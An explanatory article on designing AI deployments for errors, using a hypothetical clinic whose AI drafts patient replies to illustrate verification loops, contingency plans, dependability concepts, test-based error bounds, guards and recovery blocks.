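# Verification Loops and Contingency Planning for AI Systems in Use

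## What designing for errors means

Designing for errors means running an AI system on the assumption that some of its outputs will be wrong. An organisation that does this still tries to make errors rare, but it also plans how to find the ones that remain and how to keep working if it has to switch the system off. Most of the effort goes into verification loops, which check outputs while the system is in use and feed the findings back into it, and contingency plans, which set out what people will do when the system errs badly or stops.

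Both ideas are older than today's AI, and computer engineers had worked them out in some detail by the early 2000s. They suit AI because, according to the textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes*, a machine-learned model is best treated as an "unreliable component" that may go wrong for unknown reasons at unknown times. *Be accountable for errors*, guidance from PAIR, a Google research group on people and AI, tells product teams to plan for bad predictions from early in development, partly to find out whether AI is the right technology for the job.

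### One wrong draft, two workflows

In a hypothetical clinic, an AI system drafts 1,000 replies to patients a day. Two per cent of the drafts, or 20 a day, contain an error that matters. One of the 20 is a reply to a woman who asked how often to take her new blood-pressure tablets. Her doctor prescribed one a day, but the draft gives the dose as two a day. It is as polite and well written as the other drafts.

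In the first workflow, the clinic sends the system's drafts without checking them. The patient reads her reply at lunch and takes a second tablet that evening. Nothing at the clinic looks unusual. The system is running, the inbox is empty, and patients get answers faster than before. Two weeks later she calls because she feels dizzy, and a receptionist finds the message. If the error rate has held, the system has sent 280 wrong replies by then, and nobody knows which ones they are. The staff would like to stop using it, but it isn't clear who has the authority to decide that, and the nurses who used to write the replies now work other shifts.

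In the second workflow, a small program reads each draft before it goes out and compares any dose with the prescription on file. Two tablets do not match one, so the program holds the draft. A nurse sees the draft and the prescription side by side, corrects the reply and sends it half an hour late. On Friday the practice manager reviews the week's held drafts and notices that most involve prescriptions that doctors changed in the past few days. The AI system has been reading a copy of the medication list that updates only once a week. A technician connects it to the live list, and these errors stop.

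The clinic has also agreed on a plan for worse days. If the program holds more than 30 drafts before noon, the lead nurse turns off drafting for medication questions, and two nurses named on the rota answer those questions by hand, urgent ones first.

The second workflow still lets errors through. Suppose 12 of the day's 20 wrong drafts contradict something in the patient's record, and the program stops all 12. The other eight, such as one that falsely reassures a patient about a symptom, contain nothing the program can compare with the record, so they reach patients. The program's catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that it stops or corrects, is 60%.

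### Errors, failures and loops

An error is an output that departs from what the system's owners meant it to produce, whether or not anyone notices. A failure is an error that reaches the service or the person relying on it. The draft about the tablets was an error in both workflows but a failure only in the first. The distinction comes from dependability engineering, the study of when people can justifiably rely on a computer system. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) define a failure as the event in which the delivered service deviates from correct service, and an error as the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. They stress that many errors never cause a failure. They call the cause of an error a fault, which in the clinic was the outdated medication list.

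Whether a problem counts as a fault, an error or a failure depends on where one draws the system's boundary. Patterson (2002), in *An Introduction to Dependability*, gives the example of a disk that cannot read one of its sectors. This is a failure of the disk, because its job is to deliver the data. For an array of disks that can correct the loss, it is only a fault, and it never reaches the computer attached to the array. Likewise, the wrong draft is a failure of the AI model but an error inside the clinic's messaging service. Most of what follows depends on this distinction, because the model can fail without the clinic failing if something between the model and the patient catches the error.

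What counts as an error is not always obvious. Avižienis and colleagues define failure by the system's purpose, which a written specification may describe badly, so a reply can follow every instruction and still fail the patient. They concede that failures can be "subjective and disputable". Google PAIR similarly notes that users may see a recommendation system that is useful 60% of the time as a success or a failure, depending on what they expected. The clinic's count of 20 drafts a day with "an error that matters" also depends on someone's judgment of what matters.

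A silent failure is one in which the system goes on answering normally while its answers are wrong. Staff notice a crash quickly because the work stops. They had no such cue in the first workflow. (The term needs care in older writing. For Avižienis and colleagues a silent failure is one in which the system delivers nothing at all, and the case described here is what they would call an unsignaled content failure.)

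Prevention is the work an organisation does to reduce errors before the system produces an output, such as training it, testing it and restricting the questions it may answer. Prevention would bring the 20 errors down to 15 or five. A verification loop deals with the errors that remain. In each cycle, a person or a tool checks outputs, the result determines what happens next, and the findings are used to change the system or the check. Several familiar practices look like loops but lack one of these parts.

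| Practice at the clinic | Repeats while the system is in use | Result decides what happens next | Findings change the system or the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying the system on 500 old messages before launch | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping a log that nobody reads | Yes | No | No |
| Holding suspect drafts for a nurse, with no later review | Yes | Yes | No |
| Holding suspect drafts and reviewing them every Friday | Yes | Yes | Yes |
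| Auditing a sample of sent replies, contacting patients, fixing causes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Testing before release ends when the system goes live, and no practical set of tests covers everything patients will write. Keeping a log doesn't correct errors unless someone uses it to make changes. Holding drafts without a later review protects patients, but the outdated list would keep producing the same error every week and the nurses would keep correcting it. The audit in the last row is a true loop, but it works after the fact, so its value depends on how much harm a wrong reply does before the auditor reaches it.

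A contingency plan consists of steps that people agree on in advance for when the system errs or becomes unavailable, with triggers, owners and resources. In the second clinic's plan, the trigger was 30 held drafts, the owner was the lead nurse, and the resources were two people named on a rota. An understanding that "the nurses would take over" specifies none of these. The fallback, the other way of doing the work when the AI system is unavailable, is only one part of the plan. *Planning for Mistakes* gives an example where it is easy to provide: an email program that suggests replies still works if the suggestion service goes down. A fallback is harder to provide for a clinic that has come to depend on its drafts, because writing 1,000 replies a day at three minutes each takes 50 hours of nursing time.

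### Where the idea comes from

Designing for errors comes partly from research on human error in the 1980s. In his 1983 paper *Design rules based on analyses of human error*, Donald Norman looked for design principles that would minimise both errors and their effects. He worked from slips, in which a person intends the right thing but does another. Norman and Clayton Lewis updated the principles in a 1986 chapter called "Designing for Error". According to Rizzo, Parlangeli and colleagues (1996), in *HCI in Italy*, their guidelines were among the few at the time that dealt with detecting errors as well as avoiding them.

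Norman proposed that people detect an error either by comparing what they did with what they expected to do or by running into a bad result. The comparison works well for slips, but Rizzo and colleagues found that it works poorly for what psychologists call mistakes, where a person correctly carries out a wrong intention, because the expectation itself is wrong. For example, a nurse who wrongly believes that the tablets are for twice-daily use will compare the draft with that belief and approve it.

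Norman's best illustration is the loss of Phobos 1, a Soviet space probe. A controller left one letter out of a command, and the shortened command happened to start a test sequence meant only for use on the ground. The probe began to tumble and never recovered. One report attributed the loss to "malignant bad luck". Norman asked why nobody blamed the design of a command language in which such a small omission could have such a large effect. He argued that if electrical noise had corrupted the same signal, everyone would have blamed the designers, because engineers expect noise and add codes that detect and correct it. He wanted them to expect human slips in the same way. The chapter *Designing for Human Error* likewise calls the total elimination of human error a futile pursuit and recommends systems in which errors can occur without unacceptable consequences.

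Computer engineers had meanwhile been building a vocabulary for faults in machines. A joint committee began work on it in 1980, and that work later led to the 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues, which sorts the ways to make a system dependable into four groups. Fault prevention stops faults from getting in, fault removal reduces those already there, fault forecasting estimates how many remain and what they will do, and fault tolerance avoids service failures when faults are present. Verification loops are a form of fault tolerance, as are recovery blocks, an early technique in which a program tests its own result and tries a second routine if the test fails.

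The third source is recovery-oriented computing, a joint project of Stanford and Berkeley that began around 2001. Brown and Patterson (2001), in *Embracing Failure*, cited a survey in which 65% of internet sites had suffered an outage visible to customers in the previous six months, while every major vendor was advertising high availability. They thought the vendors had relied on false assumptions that builders could make failure rates negligible, that they could predict how systems would fail, and that repairs would go smoothly. The first assumption failed at scale. Memory faults disabled only about 1% of the computers in Google's search cluster in a year, but the cluster had around 8,000, so the company lost more than one a week. (In the same way, the clinic's 2% amounts to 20 errors a day, though any one patient might never meet one.) Fox (2002), in *Toward Recovery-Oriented Computing*,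 described faults, bugs and operator mistakes as "facts to be coped with, not problems to be solved".

That slogan goes further than the project did. Brown and Patterson presented recovery as a complement to reliable hardware and tested software, meant to handle the failures they don't prevent, and wanted operators to practise it in realistic drills. Fox admitted that his evidence of success was so far anecdotal. In *Recovery-oriented computing* (2004), Candea, Brown and colleagues called for several lines of defence because recovery can fail too.

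Researchers have since applied this thinking to AI. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) contrast two ways of gaining confidence in a system that contains AI. One is to seek evidence that the AI component behaves well. The other, which they favour where feasible, is to trust that component as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards that engineers can understand almost completely. They regard the two as ends of a spectrum, because many guards need AI themselves. For example, a guard on a self-driving car has to detect other vehicles before it can determine whether the car is about to hit one.

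### Availability, and what it leaves out

The recovery project rested on a short formula. Availability, the share of time in which a service is working, is

availability = mean time to failure / (mean time to failure + mean time to repair)

Patterson calculates the availability of a disk system with nine parts: a controller, a power supply, a fan, a cable and five disks. Their failure rates add up to 18 failures per million hours, or one every 55,555 hours, a little over six years. If a repair takes 24 hours, availability is 55,555 / 55,579, or about 99.96%, and the system is down for about 3.8 hours in an average year.

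Halving the repair time to 12 hours raises availability to 55,555 / 55,567, or about 99.978%. Doubling the time to failure instead gives the same availability, 111,110 / 111,134. Either change cuts yearly downtime to 1.9 hours. Availability depends only on the ratio of the two times, so an engineer can work on whichever is easier to change. In Patterson's example, that is probably the repair time, because making every part except the power supply and the fan perfect would raise the time to failure only to 100,000 hours, which is less than double.

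Fox adds that repair time can be measured. Disk makers of the day quoted a mean time to failure of 120 years, which few customers could verify, whereas the slowest database recoveries took days. He also thinks that users suffer less from many short interruptions than from one long one. The auction site eBay made the news in April 2002 when it was down for 280 minutes. Six minutes of downtime a week would have reduced availability by about the same amount over a year, and hardly anyone would have noticed.

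The formula helps much less when a system is available but wrong. Patterson counts a service as interrupted whenever it differs from its specification, so the formula covers such errors in principle, but in practice someone has to notice the difference before the interruption is counted. Suppose the clinic's system reads the outdated list for 14 days before anyone finds out, and the technician then takes it offline for two hours to fix it. Over a 90-day quarter, a monitor that checks only whether the system responds will show 99.9% availability. Counting the hours when the system was using bad data as downtime lowers the figure to 84%. Nearly all of the difference is detection delay, the time between an error and its discovery, which a faster repair would not reduce.

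Even the corrected figure is misleading, because the system was never completely "down" in those two weeks. It gave right and wrong answers in the same hour, most of them right. Patterson calls the up-or-down view simplified and mentions a third state, degraded service. Fox's preference for small, scattered interruptions should be reversed when the failure is wrong content, because twenty bad replies among 1,000 are hard to see and so go uncorrected. Restoring the service also does nothing for a patient who has already taken the second tablet.

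### Six premises

The case for designing for errors depends on six claims about the system and its surroundings, each of which may be true in some workplaces but not in others.

1. Some errors survive prevention. If the clinic could buy a system that made no errors that matter, the program, the Friday review and the rota would be a waste of money.

2. There is something to check outputs against. The dose had a prescription on file, and the false reassurance had nothing comparable. *Planning for Mistakes* points to an awkward fact here: spotting a wrong prediction directly is usually hard, since anyone who had the right answer to hand might not have needed the model.

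3. Checkers catch enough errors. A checker may be a program, another AI system or a person, and what counts as enough depends on the harm that the missed errors do. Averages can hide the problem. The same chapter imagines a train's obstacle detector that is right 99.99% of the time and consistently misses wheelchair users.

4. They catch them before lasting harm. A householder can turn a badly set thermostat back down. A patient cannot untake a tablet, so a check that runs a day later has to justify itself by what it saves the next patient.

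5. There is a workable fallback. Somebody must have the time, the skill and the records to do the work without the system, on the day the system goes, and for as long as it is away.

6. The arrangement prevents more harm than it costs or causes. Checks take staff time, delay correct replies and can go wrong in ways of their own. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of fire. Where designers cannot remove every source of ignition and fuel they add a suppression system, and then they have to ask what happens when the suppression system fails.

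## Prevention and contingency compared

### The case for prevention first

When errors are prevented, staff don't have to notice and correct them, and correct replies aren't delayed while a program checks for errors. Prevention also works where catching errors can't, because some harms are over before anyone could step in and others are permanent. Its supporters can add that a newer AI model usually makes fewer errors than its predecessor on the same task. On this view, an organisation should spend its money on a better model and stricter limits on what the model may do, rather than on checks and staff rotas, which some critics say make people careless anyway.

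The clinic's numbers give this view some support. The wrong replies that reach patients each day come to

failures = drafts × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

With 1,000 drafts a day, a 2% error rate and a 60% catch rate, the program catches 12 of the 20 errors and eight wrong replies go out each day. A clinic with no checks would do just as well with a model that errs 0.8% of the time, and its nurses would have no held drafts to deal with. A clinic with both the better model and the program would send about three wrong replies a day, provided that the program still caught 60% of the errors. It might catch fewer, because prevention and checking help each other most when they deal with different errors, and the program catches only drafts that contradict the patient's record. If the better model eliminates exactly those 12 errors and still makes the other eight, the program will have nothing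 to catch and eight wrong replies will still go out each day.

The best evidence that prevention can work comes from aviation. According to *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. This verification relies mainly on code reviews, automated code analysis and testing, which are slow and expensive but well understood. The accidents that did happen stemmed from problems in the requirements themselves. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which involved a flight-control feature called MCAS, the designers had not addressed the possible failure of a single sensor or its consequences.

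So even in aviation, some errors in the engineers' understanding of what the system had to do survived prevention. Aviation also does not rely on prevention alone, since its safety requirements include defence in depth, which means that no single fault may lead to a catastrophe. Its record also depends on engineers knowing how their software works in every circumstance. Bloomfield and Rushby think that such knowledge is seldom feasible for learned behaviour, so developers of AI systems have to rely much more on testing.

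### What clean tests can show

Suppose the clinic buys a better model, tests it on 300 old messages and finds no errors that matter. The old model would have made about six. This suggests the new model is an improvement, but estimating how much of one takes a short calculation.

Call the error rate p. If the tests are independent, the chance that one draft is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n drafts in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the error rate, the less likely a clean run becomes. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

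(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small error rates ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

For 300 clean tests the bound is 1% (0.99% without the approximation), which at 1,000 drafts a day means up to 10 wrong drafts. Doctors know the formula as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons when some were claiming no deaths, or even no complications, in their series of keyhole operations. The paper advises using it for more than 30 cases.

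| Clean tests in a row | Upper bound on the error rate | Wrong drafts that the result cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100 a day |
| 300 | 1% | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 a day |
| 1,095,000 | 0.00027% | 1 a year |

Somebody has to judge every one of those test replies. At three minutes each, 3,000 replies take 150 hours, and those in the last row would take almost 55,000 hours. A single error among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%, or 16 wrong drafts a day. After fixing that error, the clinic would need to test 300 new messages to claim the original bound, because it would have adjusted the system to the old ones.

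The true error rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, so a clean run does nothing to prove the first premise, that some errors survive prevention. It also does little to refute that premise, and an organisation that can't rule out 10 wrong drafts a day has reason to plan for them.

Bloomfield and Rushby, in their report on dependability, use the rule that if a system has run for n hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, it has about a 50–50 chance of running another n hours without failing. By the same reasoning, 300 clean tests give the clinic an even chance that its next 300 drafts will be clean, and it sends that many in less than a third of a day. If every error rate was equally likely before testing, the chance of a full day of clean drafts is 301/1,301, or 23%.

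Aviation regulators want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion hours of flight. Testing alone would take around a billion hours to support that, or 115,000 years, and 1,000 copies running side by side would still need more than a century. Aircraft makers therefore combine tests with good reasons to believe that the design contains no dangerous faults. If they are already 95% confident of that, n hours without failure justify expecting about 10n more. They can also proceed in stages, with 10,000 hours of testing covering a first year of 100,000 flying hours and that year's experience counting towards the next. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this tenfold extrapolation may not be justified for systems with machine-learned parts, since developers can't give the reasons why such a system will behave well.

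The bound is also easy to misuse because it is the highest plausible error rate, not an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper bounds to be safe may backfire in later decisions. Suppose a rival product made 12 errors in 1,500 tests, a rate of 0.8%. A manager who compares this rate with the new model's bound of 1% will choose the rival. Yet a system with a 0.8% error rate would pass 300 tests without an error only 9% of the time, so the evidence favours the new model. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* calls comparisons that mix methods in this way incoherent, and notes that the pessimism compounds when people combine several bounds.

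### When conditions change

The derivation assumed that the test messages resemble the live ones and that the error rate stays put. Neither assumption is safe for long.

Perhaps only 60 of the clinic's 300 test messages were about medication. The bound for those is 3/60, so the clean run cannot rule out a 5% error rate on medication questions. Suppose that is the true rate and the model makes no errors on anything else. While a fifth of the inbox concerns medication, the overall error rate is 1%, equal to the overall bound. Then a drug shortage forces doctors to switch hundreds of patients to a different tablet, and medication questions rise to three-fifths of the inbox. The overall error rate rises to 3%, or 30 wrong drafts a day, which is three times the bound even though the model has not changed.

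The model can change too. A technician may edit its instructions, or the supplier may replace the model behind the same interface without telling anyone. The clinic then has no tests of the system it is using, however many it ran on the old one. Researchers have measured similar declines in clinical systems after release. Fresh tests after every known change will restore the bound for the new version, but someone has to check live outputs to detect unannounced changes. So a clinic that relies on prevention needs a verification loop to know whether its prevention still works.

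### Anticipation and resilience

The choice between preventing harm and coping with it is an old one in the study of public risk. Its best-known treatment is *Searching for Safety* (1988), by the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, which is about how societies deal with the dangers of new technology. He calls the two strategies anticipation and resilience in the chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience*. Anticipation is an effort, usually under central control, to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. Banning a drug is an example. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers once they appear, and to learn from them. His example is an industry that can create new drugs for new diseases.

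Wildavsky thinks resilience is usually better than anticipation, because people are bad at predicting. He thinks anticipation is better only under strict conditions, which he lists as "know what, know when, know how, know how much, act as indicated". In his review essay *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Short (1990) reduces these to two conditions, that people can predict what will happen and that they know what to do about it. If either is missing, Wildavsky wants more resilience and less anticipation, since a wrong preventive measure can do harm and use up money that would have paid for a response.

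The clinic's errors fit this distinction quite well. The outdated medication list met both conditions once the staff had found it, so fixing it was clearly right. By contrast, everyone can predict that some drafts will contain false reassurance about symptoms, but nobody at the clinic knows how to stop the model from producing it.

Wildavsky's position was less one-sided than his slogans suggest. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written just after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) described the choice as one of balance and accepted that leaving everything to resilience would overload people's capacity to respond. He would guard against the most likely or most dangerous evils and deal with the rest as they came. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had already written that when the slightest error could spread into a catastrophe,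 people need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

Wildavsky's critics mostly accept that both strategies have a place and disagree about the balance. Short thinks the preference for resilience rests on assumptions that are questionable and at worst dangerous. He points out that public-health monitoring, which has made societies much better at responding to disease, might not exist if governments had anticipated as little as Wildavsky wanted. He also objects that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms across a whole society and pays little attention to who suffers the harms. This objection applies directly to AI. When the clinic learns from a wrong reply, later patients benefit, but the harm falls on the woman who took the second tablet.

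It is less clear how to handle dangers that are both unfamiliar and catastrophic. Katzman (1988), in the *Cato Journal*'s *Book Reviews*, recommends anticipation for familiar technologies whose accidents are not catastrophic, and a general ability to respond for unfamiliar ones. This is hard to reconcile with the advice to anticipate anything one could not recover from. Both seem partly right, because anticipation is more necessary when a danger could be catastrophic but harder when it is unfamiliar. Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, finds risk-based and resilience-based analysis about equally suitable for such threats, partly because people rarely know nothing about a threat.

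Wildavsky argued from selected examples about whole societies, so his work can suggest useful questions for a clinic but is not evidence about its software. His two categories also don't map neatly onto prevention and contingency. The program that compares doses, for example, exists because somebody anticipated wrong doses. Prevention and contingency differ in how much people have to know beforehand. To prevent an error, they need to know its cause and a remedy. To build a check, they only need to know what the error looks like, and to arrange a fallback, only that the system might become unusable. The drawback of relying on so little foresight, according to an Econlib article by Aaron and Adam Wildavsky, is that resilience depends on a stock of general resources, such as knowledge, money and organisational capacity, that people can apply to problems they did not expect.

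### Two families of rules

Regulators have written both approaches into rules, mostly without connecting them. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) divides the rules that apply to AI in British and European finance into two families. One covers whether people can rely on an AI system, and the other, written on the assumption that systems will fail, covers whether the service survives.

| | Rules on trustworthy AI | Rules on operational resilience |
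|---|---|---|
| What they apply to | The AI system | The service that depends on it |
| What counts as failure | Harm, bias, opacity or a prohibited use | Unavailability, or disruption beyond what is tolerable |
| How they treat suppliers | As sources of documents and compliance duties | As points where many services could fail together |
| Examples | The EU's AI Act; the international standard ISO/IEC 42001; the US government's voluntary framework for managing AI risk | UK operational resilience rules; the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act |

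A bank whose model is accurate, fair and well documented can satisfy the first column and still be in trouble under the second if it has no way to carry on when the supplier withdraws the model. Shelby thinks firms miss this because different departments handle the two sets of duties and rarely share a register. He also thinks firms can't put off contingency planning, because the resilience rules already apply, whereas the EU has deferred the main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

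Shelby's most telling example shows a weakness in the resilience rules. A lender uses a model to score credit applications, then moves into a new group of customers who differ from those in the model's data. The model still scores every application on time, but its scores fit the new customers less and less well. UK rules require financial firms to set an impact tolerance, the greatest disruption they will accept for each important service, and firms commonly express it as a length of time. Because the service is never down, the lender never breaches a tolerance expressed that way. The clinic's outdated medication list failed silently in the same way. Shelby proposes that firms also set tolerances for correctness, deciding in advance how wrong a model may become before they treat it as failed, and that they monitor its inputs and outputs to detect when it reaches that point.

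Shelby also proposes that firms sort their AI systems by how much a service depends on them and how easily the firm could do without them. A customer-service chatbot backed by a fully staffed call centre is important but replaceable. A model that screens payments for signs of crime is a greater concern if the bank has dismantled its earlier rules engine, because the bank then has no fallback. The chatbot can also become hard to replace if managers cut call-centre staff to save money. Shelby does not count a documented fallback as a control if it has no resources. When many services rent their models from the same supplier, he proposes that the firm assess the supplier as a separate risk.

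This argument rests on the text of the rules and three invented cases. One coherent example is enough to show that a trustworthy system can leave a service fragile, and the credit model case likewise shows that a service can be available and wrong. But Shelby has no figures on how many firms have the gap he describes, or on whether firms that follow his method suffer fewer or shorter failures. He concedes that his categories are qualitative and still need calibrating, and that monitoring for correctness is considerably harder when a firm rents a model through an interface, can't see inside it and may not hear of a new version. The two families also partly overlap. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which can double as a fallback if the firm keeps enough trained people to do the work.

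### A dose that takes effect at once

Relying on either approach seems risky when an AI system acts directly on a patient. For example, a hospital system might read a patient's blood pressure every minute and set the rate at which a pump delivers a powerful drug. The pump responds immediately, and a large overdose can do permanent harm within minutes.

A contingency plan alone is too late here. A nurse who sets the pump by hand is a good fallback if the system crashes, but she can't remove a dose already in the blood. She also can't approve 1,440 settings a day for each patient.

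It is hard to prove that prevention alone is enough. If the hospital will accept at most one dangerous setting in 100,000, it needs 300,000 tests with no dangerous setting. One patient supplies 1,440 settings a day, so 300,000 settings take about 208 days of treatment. The hospital would need much more data than that, because settings a minute apart in the same patient are far from independent. The result would still cover only patients like those in the tests.

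It is better to put a simple guard between the AI system and the pump. The guard blocks any rate above a maximum for the patient's weight, and any sudden jump. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar device in nuclear plants, where protection systems keep pressure, temperature and flow within set limits without a detailed picture of the core. The guard only compares numbers, so engineers can verify it with the methods that work for aircraft. Like contingency planners, the designers assume that the AI system will err, but the guard stops the worst doses before they reach the patient.

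The guard can still allow a wrong dose. If its limit is 10 millilitres an hour and the patient needs three, it will allow a setting of nine. Tighter limits would prevent this but would also block some correct doses in emergencies. The limits themselves can also be wrong. If someone enters a weight of 154 pounds in a field meant for kilograms, the guard will allow 2.2 times the proper maximum, and the AI system, which uses the same record, may well set the rate that high. This is a shared failure, in which two safeguards fail for the same reason. The hospital therefore still needs a separate alarm on the patient's blood pressure and a nurse close enough to respond to it. If no set of limits can prevent serious harm while still allowing treatment, the hospital should have the system suggest a rate and a clinician set it.

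### Matching the approach to the task

How to divide effort between prevention and contingency planning depends mostly on how quickly an error does harm and whether anyone can undo it. Several other features of a task also favor one or the other.

| Feature of the task | What it calls for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is immediate or permanent | Prevention, including a guard that acts before the output takes effect | Finding the error later cannot help the person it harmed |
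| The error is familiar and has a known remedy | Prevention | Removing the cause once is cheaper than catching the error every week |
| Harm is small and easy to reverse | Contingency | People can correct errors as they appear |
| The acceptable error rate is lower than any affordable test could confirm | Contingency, or a narrower job for the system | Nobody can show that prevention has worked |
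| Inputs, users or the model itself keep changing | Contingency | Old test results stop applying |
| The service cannot stop | A fallback, however accurate the system is | A system that never errs can still go down |

Many tasks have features from several rows of the table. The clinic's medication replies can do serious harm, and the mix of questions keeps changing, so these replies need a live medication list and a dose check, as well as a nurse who can take over. Its replies about opening hours need only a correct timetable and a telephone number for patients who arrive to find the clinic closed.

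## What an output can be checked against

The second premise is that there is something to check outputs against. A checker can only catch an error if it has a reference, meaning something to compare the output with that helps decide whether it is right. Its catch rate therefore has two parts:

catch rate = share of errors that have a usable reference × share of those that the comparison catches

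The program catches 60% of the clinic's wrong drafts because 60% of them contradict the patient's record, and it stops all of those. A cleverer program using the same record could not catch more. To catch any of the eight missed drafts, the clinic has to compare them with something other than the record.

### One loop, step by step

A man asks the clinic whether he can eat before tomorrow's blood test, and the AI system drafts a reply telling him to have breakfast as usual. The checking program finds the test on his record and looks it up in the laboratory's list of instructions. The list requires eight hours without food, which contradicts the draft.

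The program then follows rules that the clinic wrote beforehand. If the draft had matched the laboratory's instruction, the program would have passed it. Here it can repair the draft by putting in the laboratory's instruction, then repeat the comparison, because a repair can introduce a new error. If the man has two tests booked with conflicting instructions, the program escalates the draft to a nurse. If the draft also tells him to stop one of his medicines, which the clinic never lets the system do, the program blocks it and prompts a member of staff to ring him.

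The program then records the draft, the reference it used, the result and the action. It should log "compared and found right" separately from "nothing to compare". On a day when it stops 12 drafts, the other 988 go out, and if the log marks them all as passed, no one can tell how many the program never checked. On Friday the practice manager reads the log and finds that the program has been holding correct drafts because the laboratory abbreviates the names of some tests. She adds the abbreviations to the check and leaves the AI system unchanged.

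*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving an AI system more independence only where each safeguard has a measurable signal, an action fixed in advance and a named owner for escalation. This is a design argument and is not backed by a trial. The paper also warns that "prompts are not enforceable constraints". Telling the clinic's system to follow the laboratory's list may reduce errors, but a person or a program still has to compare the draft with the list.

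### Five kinds of reference

References differ in how firmly they settle whether an output is right. The firmest is a formal rule, a condition that a program can evaluate mechanically, such as that a date must exist, the items on a bill must add up to the total, or a dose must fall within a permitted range. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an AI-controlled drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can detect whether it is inside, and an ordinary guidance system can bring it back. But the drone could survey the wrong farm without crossing the boundary, just as a wrong dose could pass the drug pump's guard.

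Source documents catch some of those errors. The prescription on file shows that this woman should take one tablet a day, even though two would be a normal dose for someone else. The comparison takes some interpretation, since "one each morning" and "once daily" have to count as the same thing. It also works only if the document is right. If the doctor typed the wrong dose, the program will pass a draft that repeats the mistake and hold one that corrects it.

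If no document contains the answer, a second calculation may supply it. For example, if a patient needs an injection every 12 weeks, a separate program can work out the next date from the last one and compare it with the date in the draft. Engineers have used a more elaborate version, in which several independently written programs do the same job and another program looks for agreement among their outputs. Avižienis points out that the same comparison procedure can serve many jobs, whereas judging a single output requires a new test for each service.

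Agreement between two systems is weak evidence that their output is correct if both could fail for the same reason, such as a wrong date for the last injection. Two systems that each fail once in 10,000 cases would fail together only once in 100 million if their failures were independent. Bloomfield and Rushby call this calculation naive, because some situations are hard for every system to interpret, and nobody can feasibly test whether the failures are independent. The same problem arises when one AI system checks another.

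Experts can judge outputs that can't be checked against any of these references. If a system tells a patient that chest tightness on the stairs is nothing to worry about, a nurse will know that the reply is unsafe even if nothing in the patient's record contradicts it. But nurses might disagree about a milder symptom, and they can't account for something the patient didn't mention.

The patient's later outcome is closest to what the clinic cares about, whether the patient comes to harm. But it usually arrives too late to help that patient, and it can mislead, because people can recover after bad advice and a patient who ends up in another hospital may never tell the clinic.

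The most reliable references therefore cover the narrowest questions. The clinic can be almost certain that a dose is within range, but a nurse has to judge whether a patient can safely wait until Monday.

### When the error is something missing

Omissions are harder to catch than false statements. Suppose a doctor has switched a woman from one blood-pressure tablet to another, and the system's reply gives the new dose as prescribed but doesn't mention that she should stop taking the old tablet. Every sentence in the reply is true, so checking each one against the prescription wouldn't reveal the omission.

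A program that checks each statement in the reply against the record will find nothing wrong. It could instead look for each item of the record in the reply. That would flag the missing old tablet, but also her flu vaccination, a sprained ankle from 2019 and everything else the reply rightly leaves out. Somebody has to decide beforehand which items belong. The clinic could require any reply about a changed prescription to name the tablet the patient should stop, but such a rule covers only omissions that someone has thought of.

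The patient's message is sometimes a better reference. If she asked three questions and the reply answers two, a checker can notice the missing answer without knowing any medicine. The message won't help if she never thought to ask about the old tablet.

### Recovery blocks

Programmers have had a formal version of the loop since 1975, when Brian Randell's group at Newcastle introduced recovery blocks. *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations* (Randell and Xu, 2025) describes their history. A recovery block has a primary routine, an acceptance test, and at least one alternate that does the same work as the primary in another way. The computer saves any stored value before the primary changes it. When the primary finishes, the computer runs the acceptance test. If the result passes, the program continues. If it fails, or the primary crashes or runs out of time, the computer restores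 the saved values and tries an alternate, whose result has to pass the same test. If every alternate fails, the block reports an error to the larger block around it, which can try an alternate of its own.

*Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques* (Melliar-Smith, 1983), a report for NASA, describes a program that sorts a list of numbers. Its acceptance test checks that the output is in order and has the same total as the input. Given 5, 1 and 3, the program should return 1, 3 and 5. A faulty routine that returned 3, 3 and 3 would pass, because those numbers are in order and add up to nine. Testing that the output contains exactly the original numbers would catch this error but would take more computing.

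Such gaps matter more than a shortage of alternates. Let f be the chance that a routine makes an error, and g the chance that the test misses it, so that the catch rate is 1 − g. With one alternate, a wrong result can get out in two ways. The primary errs and the test misses it, or the test catches the primary's error but then misses one by the alternate:

chance of a wrong result = f × g + f × (1 − g) × f × g

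Suppose the clinic had a second AI system, also wrong 2% of the time, redraft every reply that the program stopped. With f = 0.02 and g = 0.4, the first term gives eight wrong replies a day and the second adds about one every ten days. A third system would run only about once a week, when the program had rejected both earlier drafts. Halving g, however, would cut the eight wrong replies to four. Melliar-Smith finds the same pattern in programs with many nested blocks, where adding routines beyond the second barely changes the chance of an undetected error. The main benefit of an alternate is that work can continue without a nurse.

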